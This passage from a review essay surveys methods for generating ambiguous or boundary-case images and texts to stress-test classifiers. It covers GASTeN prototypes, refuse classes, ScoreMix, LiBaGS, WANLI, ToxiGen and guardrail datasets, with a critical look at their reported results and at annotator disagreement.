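A person had to notice the missing stroke. In a later poster, Gomes and colleagues consider two ways to automate this step. Subgroup discovery would group the pictures and have a vision-language model describe each group. The descriptions would be easy to add to documentation, but they would depend on the model's quality, and one picture can belong to several groups. Concept-based explanation would instead look for visual features that lower confidence. Gomes and colleagues note that low confidence can also come from a missing feature, which is what happened with the 7s.

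The combination of clustering and explanation is not yet published. *Stress Testing Models to Understand their Decisions* (Gomes, 2026), a talk given in May, still described it as work in progress. The talk's example of an output is the single word "puppies", for pictures between golden retriever and Labrador. A tester could check such a label by comparing the classifier's confidence on real photographs of puppies and adult dogs.

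In *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, Pohland and Tomlin (2025) take a picture that a classifier is unsure about and generate a similar one that it classifies confidently. They then give both pictures to a language model that accepts images and ask it to explain the low confidence. Including the second picture greatly improved the explanations. Pohland and Tomlin could measure this because their test pictures had six known causes of low confidence, so they could check whether each explanation was right. The prototypes for 7 and 1 had no known causes to check an explanation against.

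A fluent description of a classifier's errors can still name the wrong cause. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) point out that methods for finding groups of errors usually produce explanations that are disconnected from how the classifier reached its answer. Their paper, *CB-SLICE*, uses concept bottleneck models, which first score a list of named concepts and then predict the class from those scores. This ties the explanation to the prediction, but a tester can't apply it to an ordinary network that has already been trained.

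### What goes into a model card

In a seminar abstract, Gomes (2024) describes a model card as a report that summarises a model's performance, limitations and ethical considerations. Developers can usually fill in the performance section from a test set. The limitations section is harder, because they can't tell from an accuracy of 98% which pictures the model misclassifies. Prototypes could provide examples for that section, and Cunha and colleagues had already put GASTeN pictures into model cards.

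A prototype on its own shows that the classifier is unsure about at least one picture of this kind. It doesn't show how often such pictures occur in use, because GASTeN makes them on purpose. To make the entry useful, the developer would have to find similar real pictures and measure the classifier's accuracy on them. A hypothetical entry might read: "The classifier is less reliable on 7s with a short or broken top stroke. These make up 4% of the 7s in the test set, and accuracy on them is 91%, compared with 99% on the rest."

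A sample entry in Gomes's talk, for a system that writes reports on chest X-rays, lists a group of patients (those with pacemakers), a failure (missed lung masses) and its size (a 30% drop). Gomes also warns that a badly chosen definition of stress can lead to wrong findings or missed failures, and that synthetic data can introduce its own biases. A model card should therefore explain how the developer made the synthetic images.

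### Training a classifier to refuse

A developer can train the classifier to refuse uncertain pictures instead of warning users about them. De Jong's thesis distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for inputs where the classes overlap, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data. The simplest approach is to refuse whenever confidence falls below a threshold. De Jong instead gave the network a third output, so that it could answer "8", "0" or "refuse".

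The examples for the third class came from AutoGASTeN, a version of GASTeN that searches for good training settings automatically. De Jong grouped the generated pictures with the clustering method described above and picked the low-confidence clusters by hand. For 8 and 0, the training data contained 5,851 real 8s, 5,923 real 0s and 5,822 generated pictures labelled "refuse". The test data contained the usual digits and 1,028 generated pictures.

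The table gives F1 scores after three epochs. F1 combines precision (the share of a network's predictions of a class that are correct) with recall (the share of that class's inputs that it identifies), and its best value is 1.

| Classes | Without a refuse class | With a refuse class | The refuse class itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 / 0 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 7 / 1 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.98 |
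| 5 / 3 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 9 / 4 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Dress / T-shirt | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.98 |

De Jong's conclusion that the network can refuse uncertain pictures without losing performance is nearly true for the digits, but not for the clothes. Recall fell from 0.97 to 0.94 for dresses and from 0.96 to 0.94 for T-shirts, so two or three more real garments in every hundred got a wrong answer or a refusal. Some of those refusals may have been sensible, but F1 counts every refusal of a real garment as an error. The scores therefore can't show whether refusing prevented mistakes, as it is meant to. Checking that would require the network's accuracy on the pictures it answered and the share it refused.

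The near-perfect scores for the refuse class are also suspicious. Ambiguity is a matter of degree, so a network that had learned to detect it should have difficulty with borderline pictures. After three epochs, the network for 8 and 0 had almost none. Its F1 was the same whether the threshold for refusing was a refuse-class score of 0.1 or much higher, which suggests that it rarely gave that class a middling score.

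A simpler explanation is that the network learned to recognise GASTeN's pictures, since the refuse class contained only generated pictures and the other two classes contained only real ones. De Jong had already found that AutoGASTeN adds noise to bring scores closer to a tie. To rule this out, one could add clear generated 8s and 0s to the training data with the correct labels, then test the network on real handwriting that people disagree about.

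A different limitation, according to De Jong, is that someone has to decide which clusters are ambiguous, and people will disagree. The thesis also trains a new network instead of repairing the one that guided AutoGASTeN, so pictures near the old network's boundary may not be near the new one's.

*BOOD* (2025) uses generated boundary pictures to train a detector of unfamiliar inputs for novelty rejection. To make each one, it changes the features of a training picture until the classifier's answer switches, then generates a picture from the changed features with a diffusion model. De Jong treats boundary pictures as examples of ambiguity, while *BOOD* treats them as examples of unfamiliarity, and either could be right for a given picture.

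### Does retraining on boundary pictures help?

Weiss and colleagues expect a classifier to improve if it trains on clear pictures that it misjudges, but not necessarily if it trains on truly ambiguous ones. When choosing pictures to label for training, they would give ambiguous ones the lowest priority or leave them out. They support this with a diagram rather than an experiment.

The case against training on ambiguous pictures is strongest when each picture gets a single label, because that pushes the network's scores towards 0 or 1. A label of half "7" and half "1" instead trains the network to put the boundary through that picture, which helps if the boundary is currently elsewhere. Pavlovic and colleagues had good results with split labels taken from people's answers.

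There is some theoretical support for generating pictures between the classes. *Steering Diffusion Models via Class-Contrastive Influence for Few-Shot Medical Classification* (2026) guides a diffusion model towards the pictures that should help a classifier most. It estimates how much a picture would help by comparing the gradient of the loss on that picture with the gradient of the loss on validation pictures. For logistic regression, the paper shows that the most helpful example is roughly the average of the whole dataset, which lies closer to the boundary than the average of any one class. The calculation does not measure whether a person could read such a picture.

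### ScoreMix

*ScoreMix* (Rahimi and Marcel, 2026) makes training pictures by mixing two classes inside a diffusion model. At each denoising step, the model makes one estimate for class A and one for class B, and the program uses their weighted average. The weights add up to 1 because a larger total can push pictures away from realistic ones and a smaller total can leave noise behind. The mixed pictures end up near an existing classifier's boundary between A and B, even though no classifier guides the denoising.

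Most of the experiments are on face recognition, where each class is a person. Rahimi and Marcel started with 160,000 photographs of 10,000 people and added about 200,000 mixed faces. They treated each pair as a new person, so they didn't have to decide which label a mixed face should get. This works because a face recogniser is normally used to compare two photographs, so it doesn't matter that the extra people don't exist.

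Training with the mixed faces raised average accuracy on five sets of good-quality photographs from 92.50% to 93.87%. On a harder benchmark, IJB-C, the recogniser accepted 76.45% of matching pairs, up from 70.37%, at a threshold that accepts one in a million non-matching pairs. A larger network trained only on the real photographs reached 93.32% and 72.56%, so the mixed faces helped more than the extra size.

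Training on mixed faces worked best when the recogniser already rated the two people as very different. Averaged over six measures, performance was 63.82 without mixed faces, 64.92 with mixtures of similar people and 67.44 with mixtures of dissimilar people. Both kinds of mixture used the same number of pictures, so the amount of data can't explain the difference between them. Rahimi and Marcel suspect that the generator misses the subtle differences between similar people. For digits, however, similar pairs such as 4 and 9 are the best source of pictures that people disagree about, so the best pictures for training may be a poor choice for studying ambiguity.

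In a smaller test on ImageNet, Rahimi and Marcel split each mixed picture's label between its two classes. Accuracy rose from 43.5% to 44.5% for one network and from 45.1% to 46.0% for another. Both starting accuracies are low for ImageNet, so it is unclear whether a fully trained network would gain as much.

### LiBaGS

Moturu, Goldenberg and Taati (2026), in *LiBaGS*, leave the generating to other programs and concentrate on choosing which pictures to keep. They first train a scoring model on the real data. Each candidate then gets an importance

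r = boundary weight × entropy × support

The boundary weight is close to 1 when the scoring model's top two scores are nearly equal and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. The support value ranges from 0 to 1 and is high if the candidate resembles real data. A blot can have high entropy, but its low support should exclude it.

LiBaGS also favours places with few real examples. If a region already has *c* real examples and *t* selected candidates, the estimated gain from adding one more is

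r / ((c + t)(c + t + 1))

With r = 1 and two real examples, the first candidate adds 0.17, the second 0.08 and the third 0.05. With ten real examples, the first adds only 0.009. The program stops when the best remaining gain falls below a threshold, so the number of pictures it adds is not fixed in advance.

Moturu and colleagues tested the method on "two moons" (a standard set of points in two interlocking crescents), on small pictures of 3s and 8s, and on cats and dogs from CIFAR-10 with 25 real training photographs per class. Every method that added candidates added the same number of them. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs.

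| Training data | Two moons | 3 and 8 | Cat and dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real examples only | 88.6% | 93.9% | 80.4% |
| Plus random candidates | 93.0% | 94.9% | 81.2% |
| Plus the most uncertain candidates | 94.3% | 93.9% | 80.8% |
| Plus candidates chosen by LiBaGS | 94.5% | 95.4% | 81.6% |

LiBaGS had the highest average each time, but choosing candidates at random produced between two-thirds and three-quarters of its gain. The standard deviations, between 1.6 and 3.2 percentage points, are larger than its lead over random selection. For the digits, the published averages are all consistent with a test set of 161 pictures. If that was the size, LiBaGS got between two and three more pictures right per run, on average, than training on real examples alone. The pool of candidate digits also included difficult real digits held back from training, so the gain can't be attributed to generated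 pictures alone.

Choosing the most uncertain candidates did not help with the digits and helped only a little with the cats and dogs. This fits Weiss and colleagues' warning that low confidence alone is a poor reason to train on a picture, although the pool contained junk as well as ambiguous pictures. Unrealistic pictures can also do harm. In *When Generative Augmentation Hurts* (2026), a GAN trained on only 20 images produced a narrow cluster of similar pictures, and adding them to the training data made the classifier worse. Pictures from an adapted Stable Diffusion model improved it.

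In LiBaGS, a candidate far from the boundary keeps the class that the generator was asked for. Near the boundary, its soft label comes mostly from the scoring model, which can be wrong. Suppose the generator makes a clear 3, but the scoring model has its boundary in the wrong place and gives the picture 0.52 for "3" and 0.48 for "8". The new label will be close to an even split, so training will teach the final classifier to be unsure about a clear 3. Weiss and colleagues expect this kind of picture to be the most useful for retraining, but only if it has the right label. Asking people to label the selected pictures would solve the problem, and would take only a few minutes for the roughly 47 digits selected per run.

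Filtering by support value can also remove good pictures. A 3 in a handwriting style missing from the training set is unlike the real data, so it may get a low value even though the classifier needs examples of that style. Moturu and colleagues also warn of the opposite error, in which biased real data make biased pictures look well supported.

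## Does the approach work for text?

The approach is harder to apply to text than to images because words are discrete. A program can make an image of a 4 look slightly more like a 9 by darkening a few pixels, but it can't make "some" slightly more like "all". Even if a gradient shows which change would bring a classifier's scores closer together, there may be no word that makes that change. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* that small edits to text can also drastically alter its meaning, which makes it hard to write a difficult example and still know its correct label.

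For text, a language model replaces the image generator. It assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a program builds a text by choosing one word after another. Researchers steer it by showing it examples to imitate, as in WANLI, or by adding a classifier's score to each choice of word, as in ToxiGen. They can also swap words in a finished sentence and keep the swaps that bring it closer to their goal, which is how Golan and colleagues made controversial sentence pairs.

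### WANLI

In natural language inference, a classifier reads two short texts and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, trained a classifier on MultiNLI, a set of about 393,000 such pairs, and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data. They then made new pairs as follows:

1. A program picks the quarter of the training pairs for which the score of the correct label varied most between passes.
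2. For each one, it finds four pairs with the same label that the classifier represents in a similar way.
3. The language model GPT-3 reads these five pairs and writes new ones on the same pattern.
4. The program removes obvious failures and keeps the half on which the saved copies' scores vary most.
5. Two paid workers label each remaining pair, and may revise or discard it.

The new pairs have no correct label at step 4, so the program calculates the standard deviation of each label's score across the five copies and takes the largest.

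This rule selects pairs whose scores varied during training, which is different from selecting pairs on which the classifier has low confidence. If the score for "implies" is 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 after successive passes, the standard deviation is 0.39, but the finished classifier is confident. If two labels get 0.5 each after every pass, the pair lies exactly on the decision boundary, but its standard deviation is 0, so the program would discard it.

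Wavering is also a poor guide to human disagreement. *Dataset Cartography* (2020), which introduced the measure, compared it with people's answers on an older set of sentence pairs. People agreed less on pairs whose correct label had a low average score during training, and wavering added little to what that average already predicted. The average doesn't identify boundary cases either, because a confident mistake lowers it even more than a tie does.

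Two workers labelled each of 118,724 pairs. On the pairs that neither worker revised, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Given how common each label is in the finished dataset, this means they chose different labels for roughly a quarter of those pairs. Two of the researchers relabelled 80 disputed pairs and agreed with each other on only 49%. If carelessness alone had caused the disputes, the researchers should have agreed far more often.

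In one disputed pair, the first text says violent crime has dropped by "almost half" and the second says it has not dropped by half. Whether the texts agree depends on whether "almost half" counts as "half". Such pairs remained even though the instructions asked for "challenging but unambiguous" examples. Having the same workers label ordinary MultiNLI pairs would show how much of the disagreement comes from the way the new pairs were made.

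WANLI was more clearly successful as training data. Training on WANLI instead of MultiNLI, which has about four times as many pairs, raised accuracy from 78.1% to 89.3% on HANS, a test of misleading word overlap, and from 32.4% to 41.1% on Adversarial NLI, which people wrote to fool earlier models. On MultiNLI's own development set, accuracy fell from 90.3% to about 80%. Training on an equally large set of the most variable MultiNLI pairs did worse than training on WANLI on every outside test, so selecting those pairs isn't enough to explain the gains.

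### ToxiGen

Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, used GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. Half were meant to be hateful and half harmless, and almost none contained slurs or swearwords. Most came from prompts alone, but for 14,174 of them the researchers put a hate-speech classifier, HateBERT, inside the decoding loop. The program keeps the ten best unfinished sentences at each step and ranks possible next words by

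½ ln p(word) + ½ ln c(sentence so far)

Here p is GPT-3's probability for the word and c is HateBERT's score for the wrong class. If the prompt contains hateful examples, the wrong class is "harmless". Because the weights are equal, the word with the highest product of p and c ranks highest. For example, a word with p = 0.10 and c = 0.9 has a product of 0.09, so it ranks above a word with p = 0.20 and c = 0.3, whose product is 0.06.

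ToxiGen's formula keeps rewarding a higher score for the wrong class even after that score passes 0.5, where the classifier is evenly split, so it favours confident mistakes over uncertain answers.

Steering a hateful statement towards "harmless" can make it harmless, just as a search can turn a 5 into a good 6. Hartvigsen and colleagues tested this by generating statements from 125 prompts with and without steering by HateBERT. For hateful prompts, people rated 67.7% of the unsteered statements as toxic, compared with 40.3% of the steered ones. The average rating fell from 3.75 to 2.97 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers conclude that steering produces "harder, more ambiguous examples". An average near the middle could equally come from a mixture of clearly hateful and clearly harmless statements.

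A larger sample of 8,960 statements gave the opposite result, with 66.9% of the steered statements from hateful prompts rated toxic and 57.9% of the unsteered ones. The two methods did not use the same prompts in that sample, which may explain the reversal. Steering produced more mistakes in both tests. In the larger test, HateBERT misjudged 59.0% of the toxic statements made with steering and 26.9% of those made without it.

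Three people rated each of 792 statements, some steered and some not. All three chose the same category (non-toxic, ambiguous or toxic) for 55% of the statements, with a kappa of 0.46. But only 4% of the statements scored 3, which counted as ambiguous, so a tester who kept only those would miss most of the statements that people disagreed about.

### Controversial sentence pairs

Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, adapted the idea of controversial images to sentences. They took nine language models, from simple word-frequency tables to GPT-2, and looked for pairs of eight-word sentences on which two models disagreed about which was more probable. This method selects for disagreement between models, which can occur even when both are confident.

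One method searched real sentences for pairs in which each model gave an above-median probability to a different sentence. The other rewrote a real sentence n. If A is the model meant to reject the new sentence s and B the model meant to accept it, the program minimises

log p(s | A), subject to log p(s | B) ≥ log p(n | B)

The method picks one word at a time and searches a list of 29,157 replacements, without needing a gradient. It stops after eight failed attempts in a row, then starts again from the original sentence, n, with the models' roles reversed. With GPT-2 as A and ELECTRA as B, "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" became "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". With the roles reversed, the original became "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling".

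A hundred native English speakers then chose which sentence in each pair they would be more likely to encounter. Ten people saw each pair.

| Type of pair | Pairs on which at least nine of ten people agreed |
|---|---|
| Random real sentences | 52.2% |
| Real sentences on which models disagree | 36.6% |
| Two rewritten sentences | 60.0% |
| A real sentence and its rewritten version | 67.6% |

If everyone guessed, the figure would be 2.1%. (The paper gives 1.1%, which counts agreement on only one of the two sentences.)

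Choosing real sentences on which models disagree made people agree less, while rewriting sentences to make models disagree made people agree more. Rewriting often breaks a sentence so badly that choosing between it and another sentence is easy. GPT-2 rated one result, "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope", as more probable than a nearly normal sentence, but all ten people chose the nearly normal one.

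When two clear sentences are about equally common, people will disagree about which one they are more likely to come across. So the lower agreement on real sentences doesn't mean that people found them ambiguous.

The pairs were better at exposing the models' mistakes. When a model rated a rewritten sentence at least as probable as the original, people still tended to prefer the original, and all nine models predicted people's choices worse than chance. GPT-2 matched people best overall. Language models are now far stronger, so the ranking is dated, but the same search could compare newer models.

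### Imitating confident errors

In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) collect texts that a classifier gets wrong with a confidence above a set threshold, including some altered by automatic attacks. A search for low confidence would miss these mistakes. A person or GPT-3.5 suggests why the classifier failed, or proposes a different weakness it might have, and then writes new labelled texts to match. In one film review, replacing "haphazard" with "thoughtless" caused the error, so the new examples included reviews calling a director's work thoughtless.

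Retraining on these texts reduced confident errors by 22.4% on average when GPT-3.5 wrote them and by 15.8% when people did, with similar overall accuracy. The suggested explanation, not the classifier's scores, guides the writing, so a new text won't necessarily cause a confident error or be hard for people.

Sinha and colleagues also target errors. They trained a generator on texts that people had written to fool a classifier. Adding the generator's imitations to the classifier's training data raised its accuracy on a later, unseen round of human attacks from 32.5% to 43.4%. They found that how often a generator's texts fooled the classifier did not predict how useful those texts were for training.

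### Borderline cases for moderation and model judges

Companies use classifiers called guardrails to check chatbots' messages against a policy. In *BARRED*, Mazza and Levi (2026) prompt a language model for cases near the boundary of a rule and train guardrails on the examples it writes. No classifier's scores guide the writing, so "boundary" here means whatever the language model treats as a close case.

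A panel of judge models must then all agree on the label, or the generator rewrites the case. In one example, the rule covered users who repeat a message three times. A customer asked whether adding bets would raise a payout, whether adding them would lower it, and whether removing them would lower it. The judges disagreed over whether these were the same question, so the generator replaced one with an unrelated question. Rewriting disputed cases gives cleaner training labels, but it removes the kind of case that people might also dispute.

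The generated cases were also easier than human-curated ones for all ten models tested, on both the privacy and the health rules. On privacy, for example, GPT-4.1 scored 97% on generated cases and 82% on human-curated ones. Only one person checked each generated case, so the study can't show whether people would disagree about them.

Studies with several annotators per item find disagreement, though most select difficult items instead of generating them. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) uses prompts that a strong guardrail had misclassified, and reports a kappa of 0.55 between people labelling them safe or harmful. The paper attributes this moderate agreement to the borderline prompts. But *BingoGuard* (2025), which has people grade the severity of chatbot responses, reports a similar kappa of 0.53 and describes it as comparable to agreement on earlier safety benchmarks. People may disagree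 this much about safety labels in general.

Similar problems arise when language models judge other models' answers. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tests whether models abandon a correct position under attack. Two people labeled 30 answers and agreed with a kappa of 0.395. The judge's agreement with people was similar, at 0.405 to 0.469. The paper attributes the disagreement to unclear cases near the boundary between holding firm and partly giving in. The human figure is very imprecise because it comes from only 30 answers.

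A judge can also look better than it is if researchers compare it only with a combined human label. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) finds that this often makes judges seem to match or outperform people when raters disagree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five annotators agreed on only about a quarter of the items, and the judge matched the most common label more often where annotators agreed more. This pattern is partly unavoidable, because a label chosen by two of five annotators is a weak standard.

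Language models also cannot yet replace people in finding disputed items. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested this on 348 pairs of English sentences, each with one sentence intended to be more acceptable. Native speakers did not support the intended answer for 19 pairs. Models asked to choose between the sentences agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did. But the models found only 9% to 20% of those 19 pairs, while a single person found 47%. Always choosing the intended answer would have given about 94.5% agreement without finding any of them.

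### Why people disagree about text

People who disagree about a smudged digit usually differ over what it shows. People who disagree about whether a message is hateful may understand it in exactly the same way. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, describe three causes of disagreement about safety labels:

- **Mistakes in the task.** An annotator asked to judge a chatbot's reply may judge the user's question as well. Better training and checks can reduce this.
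- **Unclear rules.** A ban on "offensive language" doesn't settle whether a teacher may quote a slur. The people who wrote the rule need to clarify it.
- **Different values.** Annotators may understand both the text and the rule but disagree about what is harmful. Someone then has to decide how to take account of their views.

Annotators can also miss a problem because they lack relevant knowledge. ToxiGen's annotators rated a message thanking "MGTOW" as non-toxic, probably because they didn't know that MGTOW is a misogynistic movement.

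In HateXplain, a collection of social media posts, annotators labelled each post and highlighted the words that mattered. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive. In 58.2% of pairs of annotators who chose different labels, at least half of the words that either annotator highlighted were highlighted by both. These pairs overlapped no less than pairs who chose the same label. They had apparently noticed the same words but set different thresholds for calling a post hateful. Training a classifier on the full distribution of labels made it appropriately uncertain about these posts but no more accurate.

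People can also agree on every detail and still weigh the details differently. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), people comparing answers to a question about leftover bananas agreed completely on the answers' individual attributes, but their agreement on which answer was better overall was only 0.40. Across the study, the majority of model judges agreed with the majority of people on 54 of 55 attribute comparisons but only 13 of 22 overall preferences.

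When annotators split evenly over a message, the entropy is the same whether they misread it, interpreted the rule differently or hold different values. Oesterling and colleagues try to separate these causes by fitting a simple model to each annotator's past labels. The model shows which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, lead that person to call a text unsafe. Where two annotators' models differ, the researchers can check whether the instructions were unclear on that point.

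Labeling the same item under two different rules can also isolate the effect of the rules. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) calls a record of an AI agent's actions ambiguous if its label changes between a strict and a lenient standard. This definition doesn't depend on the judge models under test, but it would miss a record that people find confusing under both standards. Clarifying a rule can't always resolve a dispute over values, because whoever rewrites it has to choose whose view of harm to follow.
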